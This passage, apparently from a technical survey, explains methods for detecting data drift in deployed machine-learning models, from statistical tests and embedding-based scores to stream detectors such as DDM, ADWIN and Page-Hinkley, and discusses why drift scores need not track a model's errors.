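| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
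| Classifier outputs, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS test on the classifier's outputs performed best. It is also convenient, because a deployed classifier already computes these outputs for every image. The theory behind the method covers only changes in how common each class is, but the method also worked for noise and distortion. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it was a large network and had to learn from half of the images.

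Despite the arguments against using raw pixels, tests on them detected 72% of the shifts with 10,000 images, more than tests using PCA did (63%). However, the images were small, and much of the simulated drift was noise or distortion that directly changes many pixels. A new kind of product in similar photos would be harder to detect this way.

The averages also cover shifts with very different detection rates. With 100 images, the winning method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the faintest noise 10% of the time. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it needed about 1,000 images to detect the shift half of the time.

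Rabanser and colleagues also tried to judge whether a shift was harmful. They took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the new data, obtained their true labels, and checked the deployed model's accuracy on them. They called the shift harmful if this accuracy was much lower than on the original data. They report that the check needs labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. It suits the shop's photos, which a person can label in seconds, better than its payments. However, the check covers only the most unusual images, so if 1% of photos had become unrecognizable, the shift could look harmful even though the overall error had barely risen.

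Two of their results show why such a check is useful, because in both cases harmless drift would have triggered automatic retraining. In COIL-100, a set of photos of objects on a turntable, they used one half of the rotation as reference data and the other half as new data. The tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found drift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be alike. The handwritten sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and this difference was harmless too.

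### The choice of encoder

In later work on text, the choice of encoder often mattered as much as the choice of test. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) compared encoders on samples with known amounts of drift. With no drift, MMD on weighted word counts compressed to a shorter vector gave an average p-value of 0.00, so it consistently raised false alarms. With Doc2vec, a small neural encoder, the average was 0.07. That is above the 0.05 threshold but still suspiciously low, because the p-values of a sound test average about 0.5 when nothing has changed.

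In *DetAIL*, a paper on an IBM drift tool, Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) tested three systems that decide whether a single text has drifted. When the reference data were insurance reviews and the drifted texts were film reviews, a system that averaged word vectors was right 58% of the time. One that used word vectors from the language model BERT was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and one with an encoder for whole sentences was right 99% of the time. The systems also modelled the reference data differently, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap. When the reference data were film reviews and the drifted texts were news articles, all three were right more than 94% of the time.

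A team can compute drift scores for a neural network from the network's own embeddings or from those of a general encoder trained on broad data. The choice affects which changes the score can detect. For example, a model that sorts photos by product type relies little on the background, so its embeddings should hardly change if sellers switch to white backgrounds. A general encoder's embeddings would probably change enough to trigger an alarm. Since the background makes no difference to the model's predictions, the model's own embeddings seem better for deciding whether to retrain.

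But the model's own embeddings can also hide a problem. Suppose the shop starts to sell slippers and the model gives them the same embeddings as shoes. The drift score stays low while the model mislabels every slipper. A general encoder is more likely to separate the two. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces the data to fewer dimensions can miss such changes, though they expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it on purpose. That seems optimistic for a model's own embeddings, because training leads the model to discard information that did not help it tell the old classes apart. It makes sense to use the model's own embeddings for most alarms and to check a general encoder from time to time for new kinds of input.

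A third option is to train an encoder specifically to detect drift. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) trains one on the stream itself. Its encoder turns all the examples from a short period into one vector, and the drift score is the distance between the vectors of consecutive periods.

A team cannot compare embeddings from different versions of any encoder, because each training run can give the coordinates different meanings. One version might put shoes near (1, 0) and bags near (0, 1), and the next might do the reverse. If the reference vectors come from the old version and the current ones from the new, the drift score is large even if the photos haven't changed. The team has to encode the reference photos again with the new version. Even then, scores from before and after retraining are on different scales, so a lower score doesn't show that retraining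 helped.

### DriftLens

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, use the deployed model's own embeddings. Their method, DriftLens, shortens them with PCA, usually to 150 numbers, and summarizes each window by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. The drift score is the *Fréchet distance* between the reference window (ref) and the current window (cur):

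‖μ_ref − μ_cur‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_cur − 2√(Σ_ref Σ_cur))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The calculation is fast because the reference data only have to be summarized once, but it misses any change that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

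To set its alarm threshold, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data the model did not train on and scores each against the training data. It then discards the highest 1% of scores and uses the highest remaining score. DriftLens also scores each predicted class separately, which helps people find the source of the drift.

Greco and colleagues tested it on 17 combinations of model and dataset, covering text, images and speech. The drifted examples mostly came from a class the model had never seen. The table shows how often three methods raised an alarm in three of the tests, with 1,000 examples per window. The new class was science and technology in AG News, a set of news articles, and recreation in 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts. In FairFace, a set of face images, the drifted examples came from ethnic groups missing from the training data.

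| Dataset | Share of drifted examples | DriftLens | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | none | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AG News | 5% | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| AG News | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | none | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FairFace | none | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| FairFace | 5% | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| FairFace | 20% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

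On AG News, DriftLens nearly always raised an alarm when only 5% of the articles were from the new class, while MMD and KS almost never did. On the other two datasets, MMD and KS raised alarms almost regardless of drift, which made them useless there. DriftLens scored best in 15 of the 17 cases on a measure that combines false alarms and missed drift. It took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop.

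The comparison somewhat favors DriftLens, however, because MMD and KS used the model's training data as their reference. A network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so their embeddings can differ even without drift. This probably explains many of the false alarms. DriftLens accounts for this difference by setting its threshold on data outside the training set. MMD might do much better if its reference data also came from outside the training set, as in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

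The tests also provide little evidence about whether drift predicts the need to retrain. A model trained to recognize only three news topics, none of them science, must misclassify every science article, so drift and errors occur together by design. Greco and colleagues leave the response to people, who must label some of the new data before the model can be retrained on it. After retraining, the team recomputes the reference summary and the threshold.

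### Structured descriptions of queries

Engineers who run an application built on a large language model may not be allowed to read what users type. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft handles this in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. The system, ProxyDrift, uses a language model inside the protected environment to describe each query in 17 categories, such as the user's intent, the subject and the urgency. Software measures four more, including the query's language and length. Only these descriptions leave the protected environment.

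Each query thus becomes a row in a table with 21 categorical columns, so scores for tabular data apply again. ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance d for each column, then shuffles the shares among the column's categories 50,000 times to find the average distance expected by chance. The *alignment* is 1 − d / (average shuffled distance), or zero if that is negative. If d is 0.1 and the shuffled average is 0.5, the alignment is 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average of the columns' alignments. Experts give important columns more weight, and columns that repeat the same information count for less. A high alignment means little drift, the reverse of the other scores.

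The main published result compares live traffic with test data, not with earlier traffic. Levit and colleagues compared a week of requests to create Excel files, from April 2026, with a test set that engineers had assembled by hand, and found an alignment of only 0.284. A synthetic set of about 1,000 descriptions reached 0.917, as expected, because they had sampled it from the live distributions. The old test set had also made the product look more accurate, with an average accuracy rating of 4.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.71 on the synthetic set. The low alignment was a good reason to replace the test set, but it did not by itself show that the model had become worse.

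An engineer can see which column changed, which isn't as easy with embeddings. But a new version of the model that writes the descriptions could change the scores even if users' queries stay the same.

Levit and colleagues also linked the descriptions to users' ratings. Questions about Excel files drew somewhat more complaints when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styles. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but they led engineers to a fault in the software, which had been removing some of this information to save space before the model received the file. The engineers restored the information without retraining the model, which then gave satisfactory answers for three of five sampled complaints about formulas and one of five about charts.

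## From a score to an alarm in a running stream

A test on two windows checks for drift at a single moment, so a monitor on a live stream repeats the test as new data arrive, perhaps every hour. Each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

### Testing every hour

Suppose the online shop tests its payments every hour at the 1% significance level. Even without drift, it gets about seven false alarms a month. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in the first week is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 82%. If real drift occurs once a month and the monitor always catches it, only about one alarm in eight reflects real drift, so a team that retrains at every alarm will usually be responding to a false one.

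When each window covers 12 hours, consecutive tests share most of their data. This overlap doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them come in runs, because one unusual batch of payments stays in the window for 12 hours.

The simplest remedy is to set the significance level from the number of false alarms the team will accept. One a month means a level of 1/720, or about 0.14%. This makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 payments per window, the smallest gap that the KS test flags rises from 0.061 at the 5% level to about 0.085.

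### The size of the window

*The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes a trade-off between small windows, which react quickly, and large ones, which are more stable. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 payments an hour and runs the KS test at the 5% level on two windows of equal size. One-hour windows flag a gap above 0.061, and 12-hour windows flag one above about 0.018. If an attack changes the payment amounts enough to create a gap of 0.08, the one-hour window detects it within the hour. The 12-hour window needs about three hours, because at first most of its payments are from before the attack. If the gap is only 0.03, the one-hour window will usually miss it, however long it lasts, while the 12-hour window should detect it after seven or eight hours.

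The position of the reference window matters too. If the amounts drift by 0.001 a day, two neighbouring one-hour windows never differ noticeably, but a fixed reference window would show a gap of 0.061 after two months. With a fixed reference, harmless seasonal changes also add to the gap, so the alarm may eventually stay on.

Hinder and colleagues warn that splitting the stream into badly chosen windows can make drift vanish, because each window averages over time. Two windows that each cover whole days contain the same mix of day and night payments, so the daily cycle disappears. The shop probably wants that, since an alarm every evening would be useless. But if a gang moves its orders from night to day, that change disappears too.

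### Measuring a detector

A *detector* is a rule that turns a stream of values into alarms. Three quantities describe how well it works:

- The *false alarm rate* is the number of alarms without drift per unit of time or per 1,000 examples, say.
- The *missed detection rate* is the share of real drifts that raise no alarm within an agreed period.
- The *detection delay* is the number of examples between the start of the drift and the first alarm.

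Researchers usually average detection delay over only the drifts that the detector found. A detector that misses all but the obvious drifts can therefore look fast, so the average delay means little without the missed detection rate.

No detector can avoid all missed detections. Hinder and colleagues point out that smaller changes always take more data to detect, so for any sample size some drift is too small to find. They recommend controlling false alarms rather than missed detections, since very mild drift usually does less harm.

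*ADWIN*, in the documentation of the data stream library CapyMOA, gives an example in which the values are 0 or 1 until position 999, where they jump to between 4 and 7. The detector raises an alarm 24 examples later, at position 1,023, and another at 1,055 for the same change. The detector's score in a benchmark depends on whether the second alarm counts as a success, a false alarm or neither.

### DDM and Page-Hinkley

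Many detectors monitor the deployed model's errors. They record a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, so they need the true label of every example. If those labels come from chargebacks that take a month to arrive, the alarms come at least a month late.

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced one of the best known, the *drift detection method* (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After i examples, DDM computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and it has two thresholds:

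- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

DDM starts storing examples when the error reaches the warning level. If the error then reaches the drift threshold, a new model learns from only these examples. If the error falls back below the warning level first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made 5% errors over 1,000 examples, so s_min is about 0.7 percentage points. The warning threshold is about 6.4% and the drift threshold about 7.1%. If the true error rate jumps to 10%, the average climbs slowly because it still includes the old examples. DDM warns after about 160 new examples and declares drift after about 400, which leaves about 240 for training the new model. DDM is slower after a long stable period, and would take about 960 examples to detect the same jump after 10,000 examples at 5% error.

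Gama and colleagues describe the thresholds as 95% and 99% confidence levels. These levels suit a single check, but DDM checks after every example. As evidence that DDM resists false alarms, they report that it never detected drift when used with a decision tree on census data from a single point in time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one dataset.

Several later methods modify DDM. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes RDDM, which discards old examples so that a long period without drift does less harm, and EDDM, which tracks the distance between successive errors. EDDM handles gradual drift better than DDM but is more sensitive to noise.

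*Page-Hinkley* goes back to a 1954 paper by Page on continuous inspection. It adds up how far each value xᵢ exceeds the average so far, x̄ᵢ, less a small tolerance δ:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ)

While the error rate is steady, the tolerance pulls this sum down. When the rate rises, the sum turns upwards, and the detector raises an alarm once mₜ is more than λ above its lowest value. With δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, a jump in the error rate from 5% to 10% adds about 0.045 per example at first, so the alarm takes at least 1,100 examples. A lower λ makes the detector faster but causes more false alarms. Page-Hinkley can also run on other numbers. Hinder and colleagues list a method that needs no labels because it applies Page-Hinkley to a drift score computed from the inputs.

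### ADWIN

DDM and Page-Hinkley give the user no direct way to specify how much history is relevant. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a detector that sets this amount based on the data. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows while the stream is steady. It repeatedly splits the window at many different points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than a limit ε, ADWIN reports drift and drops the oldest values until no split gives a difference above ε.

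For values between 0 and 1, the original limit is

ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), with m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, |W| is the size of the whole window, and δ is the confidence parameter, often 0.002. For a window of 1,000 error values split in the middle, m = 250 and ln(4 × 1,000/0.002) ≈ 14.5, so ε = √(14.5/500) ≈ 0.17. ADWIN therefore reacts only if the error rate changes by about 17 percentage points, for example from 5% to 22%.

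The limit is so wide because it holds for any values between 0 and 1, including ones that vary much more than a rare error does. A tighter version uses the variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/3m) · ln(2/δ′)

Menelaus, an open-source library of detectors, uses this version by default, with δ′ = δ/ln|W|. This version relies on a normal approximation, so Menelaus also offers a more conservative limit for users who want rigorous guarantees. The table shows how much the error rate must change for each version to raise an alarm when the older half has 5% errors.

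| Examples in each half | Original limit | Variance-based limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 5,000 | 5.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 50,000 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

If 3% of payments are fraudulent, a model that starts to miss all of them raises its overall error rate by at most three percentage points. With 500 examples in each half, that increase is too small to exceed either limit. A team can track errors on fraudulent payments separately, but it then has far fewer examples.

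Slow drift is hard for ADWIN too. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 5% by one point every 10,000 examples. After 10,000 examples, the halves of the window differ by only half a point, far below the variance-based limit of 2.3 points. The gap grows with the window while the limit shrinks, and they meet at about 27,000 examples. ADWIN eventually detects this drift, unlike a pair of short neighbouring windows, but only after the error rate has risen from 5% to about 7.7%.

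In both Menelaus and another library, Frouros (*ADWINConfig*), ADWIN has a default δ of 0.002 and checks for drift every 32 examples. That interval probably explains the delay in the CapyMOA example, since both alarms came at multiples of 32 if the examples are counted from one. ADWIN's guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm to δ at each check, which allows, on average, at most one false alarm every 500 checks, or 16,000 examples. The actual rate is usually lower because the limits are conservative.

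ADWIN reacts to a change in either direction, so it also raises an alarm when the model improves. A team that uses it as a retraining trigger should check the sign of the change first.

### Detectors that watch inputs

ADWIN needs only a stream of numbers, which don't have to be errors. The R package heimdall mainly applies it to a numeric input column, which requires no labels. But ADWIN compares averages, so it can't detect that payment amounts have become more varied if their mean stays the same.

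*KSWIN* compares the whole distributions of an older and a recent window of n values each. It reports drift when the KS statistic exceeds √(−ln(α)/n), where α is the significance level. With α = 0.01, the limit is about 0.30 for windows of 50 values and 0.07 for windows of 1,000. Khan and Sadaoui describe KSWIN as monitoring errors, but on a stream of zeros and ones the KS statistic is just the difference between the two windows' error rates. KSWIN therefore has an advantage over ADWIN only when the data can take more than two values, as payment amounts and risk scores do.

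Running a KS test after every payment would normally mean sorting both windows each time. The *incremental KS test*, which dos Reis and colleagues published in 2016, avoids this by updating the statistic as single values enter and leave the windows. With this method, constant checking takes little computation but still produces as many false alarms.

### Thresholds that follow the stream

A fixed threshold on a drift score does not account for how much the score normally varies. One column may score around 0.03 on an ordinary day and another around 0.10. An *adaptive threshold* is based on the column's own recent scores, for example three standard deviations above their average over the last 30 days. If those scores averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a score above 0.06 raises an alarm. SAMM's percentile rule works in a similar way, and so does HDDDM, a detector in Hinder and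 colleagues' survey that compares histograms of each column.

This method adjusts to each column without anyone choosing a number, and it can allow for regular cycles by comparing Saturdays only with Saturdays. Its weakness is that drift enters the history and raises the threshold. If the score jumps to 0.08 and stays there for a week, the average of the last 30 days rises to about 0.04 and the standard deviation more than doubles. The threshold is then about 0.11, so a further jump to 0.10 raises no alarm. Leaving flagged days out of the history prevents this, but then a permanent and harmless change keeps the alarm on until someone resets it.

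### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A level of 1/720 limits how often false alarms occur, but there will still be many over the years. A stricter aim is to limit the chance of *ever* raising one to 5%. The Bonferroni correction cannot do this directly, because an endless stream has no final number of tests to divide by. One solution is to divide the 5% unequally and run the k-th test at a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitor runs, but they soon become so strict that after a year of hourly tests on 1,000 payments per window, the KS test would flag only gaps above about 0.15.

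*Sequential tests* do better by accumulating evidence from one check to the next. One way to build such a test is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the model's error rate has risen above its normal 5%. The gambler's money doubles with every error and is multiplied by 0.9/0.95 with every correct prediction. If the error rate is still 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.9/0.95) = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 500 chance of ever turning €1 into €500. An alarm set at €500 therefore has at most a 0.2% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how often the team checks.

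If the error rate is 10% from the start, the gambler typically reaches €500 after about 300 examples. If the change comes after 10,000 examples, the gambler has lost almost everything by then and needs about 8,400 more examples to win it back. The usual fix is to divide the first euro among many gamblers who start at different times, giving 1/(k(k + 1)) euros to the one who starts at example k. The guarantee covers their combined money, and detecting the late change now takes about 1,200 examples.

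*CUSUM*, a close relative of Page-Hinkley, can be seen as giving the gambler a fresh euro whenever less than €1 is left. It detects the late change in about 300 examples but lacks the lifetime guarantee. With the alarm at €500, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 500 examples apart on average. A team that would rather have a few false alarms than a long delay may still prefer CUSUM, with the alarm set higher.

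These figures assume that the normal error rate is known exactly, which it rarely is. The method also works on inputs, without labels. If a quarter of the shop's payments are normally above €60, the gambler can bet on that share instead of on the error rate.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Nobody knows exactly when drift occurred in most real data, so researchers have often tested detectors on artificial streams. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, instead inserted drift into seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest types and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already had, then changed everything after a random point, either at once or gradually. They used four kinds of change and ran 50 trials for each kind on each dataset:

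- removing rows with above-median values in one column
- shuffling the order of the columns
- making one class rarer
- giving one class the label of another

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning from each new example. For each dataset, they tuned every detector on the other six. An alarm counted as correct if it came no later than a set number of examples after the drift was complete, ranging from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

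The table gives the F1 scores of eight detectors for abrupt drift. F1 combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of drifts the detector finds. It is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if precision or recall is very low. SEED and STEPD compare recent errors with older ones. GMA uses a moving average of the errors. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the deployed one and monitors how well it does so, and ABCD(X) monitors the inputs.

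| Detector | Needs labels | Rows removed | Columns shuffled | Class rarer | Class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | yes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | yes | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | yes | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | yes | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GMA | yes | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Page-Hinkley | yes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| STUDD | no | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
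| ABCD(X) | no | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors, and Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when the kind of drift is unknown. Even so, SEED found only 58% of the abrupt relabellings and 29% of the abrupt row removals. GMA found almost every drift, but at least nine in ten of its alarms were false. Gradual drift was harder for most detectors. When the row removal was gradual, SEED found 19% of the drifts, and only 9% of its alarms were correct.

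ABCD(X) shows that a detector that monitors inputs can still miss changes in them. It was almost perfect when the columns changed places, and it could hardly have detected the relabelling, which leaves the inputs unchanged. But it also missed 99% of the abrupt row removals, even though these removed half of one column's range from the inputs. ABCD(X) compresses the inputs and measures how well it can reconstruct them. The remaining rows resemble rows it has already processed, so it probably reconstructs them as well as before.

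Detectors that watch errors may be less at fault for missing the row removals, because the removals leave P(Y|X) unchanged and so may not have made the model any worse. The tree also keeps learning and may recover before an alarm, which makes drift harder to detect than with a fixed model. In other ways the test is easier than practice, because labels arrive immediately and the shuffling removes the daily and weekly cycles that would cause alarms in a live stream.

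Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, show how much a detector's results depend on the model it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM's false alarms were on average about 238,000 examples apart when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, and about 1,400 apart when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays much the same across models, but some of their scores vary widely between models. When they relabelled a class in the electricity data, Page-Hinkley's F1 was zero with two of the five models and 0.78 with another.

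Iovine and colleagues fed ten detectors the errors of one simple classifier, in nine configurations, to separate the detectors' effects from the model's. They used 16 real and artificial streams with known drift points, kept the detectors' default settings, and did not count repeated alarms for the same drift as false. Cerqueira and colleagues count such repeats as further correct alarms in their precision and recall, which raises the scores of a detector that keeps firing. No detector was best on every measure in Iovine and colleagues' tests. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but both it and SEED were prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow.

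Benchmark results differ most for Page-Hinkley. Cerqueira and colleagues call it ineffective whatever its settings, while Iovine and colleagues find its overall score competitive because it raises so few false alarms. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do on another team's model. SEED and STEPD seem reasonable starting points when labels arrive quickly. A team can get better evidence by copying the insertion method, which means taking old data from its own stream, adding the changes it fears, and counting the alarms before and after. Leaving the data in their original order would keep the weekly cycle in the test.

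### What an alarm establishes

The first premise of the argument for retraining was that a high drift score shows that the data have changed. This premise holds up well if the threshold allows for repeated testing and the team has checked the false alarm rate on stable data. An alarm then shows only that the two windows differ by more than chance would explain.

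## Why a drift score need not track a model's errors

The second premise of the argument for retraining, that changed data mean more errors, is sometimes false. It is plausible because a deployed model is fixed, so its true error rate can change only if the data do. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) write in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that most deployed models degrade over time. They add that a change in the data does not always affect a model's performance, so detectors that compare distributions can raise false alarms. In one fraud dataset, 190 of 428 columns shifted with no consistent loss of accuracy.

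### Two ways for the error to change

Suppose 80% of the shop's payments come from established customers (group A) and 20% from new ones (group B). The model misclassifies 10% of the payments in A and 30% of those in B. These error rates are far higher than a real fraud model's, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

In general, let p(x) be the share of payments with input x and r(x) the model's error rate on them. The overall error is Σ p(x) · r(x), and its change from the reference window to the current one splits into two terms:

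change in error = Σ (p_cur − p_ref) · r_ref + Σ p_cur · (r_cur − r_ref)

The first sum, the *input term*, is positive when payments shift towards inputs where the model makes more errors, and negative when they shift away from them. The second sum, the *conditional term*, covers changes in the error rate r(x) on the same inputs. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so r(x) can change only if P(Y|X) does.

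| Current window | Share of A | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | PSI of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference window | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% | 0 |
| Many more new customers | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Fewer new customers | 90% | 10% | 30% | 12% | 0.08 |
| Hardly any new customers | 97% | 10% | 30% | 10.6% | 0.36 |
| New kind of fraud in A | 80% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 0 |

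The new fraud causes the largest rise in error but leaves the shares unchanged, so PSI is zero. Any other drift score computed on the shares would also be zero. When new customers almost disappear, PSI is well above Lewis's cut-off of 0.25 for rebuilding a model, yet the error is at its lowest.

### How far the distance limits the error

A small input drift does guarantee a small input term if drift is measured by *total variation distance*. This is half the sum of |p_cur − p_ref|, or the share of payments that would have to change group to turn one window into the other. The input term is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. When the shares go from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50%, the distance is 0.3. The gap is 20 points, so the limit is 6 points, which equals the rise in the table.

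The distance sets no matching minimum on the change in error. If the model's error rate were 14% in both groups, the groups' shares could change completely without changing the overall error rate. The distance also doesn't depend on r_cur, so it doesn't limit the conditional term.

The guarantee holds only if the loss has an upper bound. A wrong classification counts as one error at most, but squared error has no such limit, so in a model that predicts payment amounts, a single enormous payment can greatly raise the average loss with almost no drift. The distance must also cover all inputs together, because scores on separate columns can stay at zero while the combinations change.

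A model's error rate can also rise while the drift score stays below its alarm threshold. If a column splits evenly between two groups, about 12% of payments can move from one group to the other before the Jensen-Shannon distance reaches 0.1, NannyML's default threshold. If the model's error rate is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, this shift could raise the overall error rate by 2.4 percentage points without triggering an alarm.

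*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar limit that also covers concept drift. A model's new error is at most its old error plus a *discrepancy*, the largest change in error that the drift causes in any model of the same type. The model with the largest change may be one that nobody would deploy. For one family of classifiers, the discrepancy equals an MMD computed on labelled data. Hinder and colleagues point out that the discrepancy can be large even if the drift does not affect the decision boundary, the line that separates the inputs of one class from those of the other.

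### When both terms change

Suppose the shares become 50 and 50 and the error in A also rises to 25%. The overall error rises from 14% to 27.5%. The formula above assigns 6 of these 13.5 percentage points to the input term and 7.5 to the conditional term. But if the analyst changes the error in A first and the shares second, the conditional term is 12 points and the input term only 1.5. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that concept drift caused most of a loss depends partly on how the analyst splits the loss.

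A new group C would be a bigger problem. The reference window contains no payments from C, so r_ref has no value there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with both problems by comparing error rates only on inputs that are common in both windows. They weight each input by

p_ref · p_cur / (p_ref + p_cur)

which is close to zero if either window hardly contains it. The conditional term is the change in error under these shared weights. The rest of the change counts as input drift, including errors on new groups such as C. In the example, the conditional term comes to about 10.2 points and input drift to 3.3.

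The choice of weights is still a convention, although Cai and colleagues found that other sensible choices led to much the same conclusions. In practice, a domain classifier estimates the weights. The calculation needs labels from both windows, so a team can use it to explain a loss of accuracy but not to detect one from a drift score alone.

### Which term is larger in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five datasets of census and traffic records. They usually trained a model on data from one place and tested it on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 training-test pairs. In 87% of these pairs, the conditional term made up over half of the drop, so a score on the inputs would not have measured the main cause.

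A model trained on California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% of the time in Puerto Rico. The conditional term accounted for 89% of the difference. When Liu and colleagues added a column on how well people speak English, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

This result suggests that whether a change counts as input drift or concept drift depends on which columns the table includes. If language affects income and the table omits it, people with identical records will have different chances of a high income in the two places. That is a change in P(Y|X), which a drift score computed only on the inputs cannot detect. If the table included language, much of the same difference would appear as a change in the inputs. A fraud model has the same weakness if its table lacks a column that distinguishes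 a new gang from honest customers.

Almost all of these pairs compare places, but a deployed model usually stays in one place as time passes. The only comparison over time used census data on public health insurance from 2010 and 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the conditional term made up only 13% of the loss. Input drift may matter more over time than the other results suggest, but this is only one pair. Liu and colleagues also selected the 169 pairs for their loss of accuracy, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how often a large drift does no harm.

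### A simulation with stable inputs

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested what monitors detect when only P(Y|X) changes. Using a survey of mental health among technology workers, they trained a classifier to predict whether a person had sought treatment. They then built a simulator in which each survey column has an equation that generates a person's answer from the answers that influence it, plus random noise.

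The strongest influence on treatment was whether a person's mental health interfered with work. Lafrance and colleagues weakened this link to half its original strength in 20 equal steps, to simulate people reporting as much interference as before but increasingly trying to help themselves. Nothing in the simulator depends on treatment, so the input distribution stayed the same.

The classifier's precision, the share of predicted treatment-seekers who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Across 50 repetitions, the first run of three steps with precision below 0.7 began, on average, when the link had lost about a third of its strength (95% interval 21% to 44%).

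Most monitors raised no alarm. The Jensen-Shannon score for the work-interference column never exceeded 0.013, against an alarm threshold of 0.1. KS tests on the three columns that most influenced the classifier did not trigger, and neither did a PCA reconstruction error. But the largest Jensen-Shannon score among all 22 input columns crossed 0.1 at 14 of the 21 points Lafrance and colleagues checked. They attribute this to sampling noise, which is consistent with the simulation, since its inputs cannot drift. Three of these alarms came in the first six checks, while precision was still above 0.73. A team that retrained on any column's alarm would have retrained during this drift, but only by chance.

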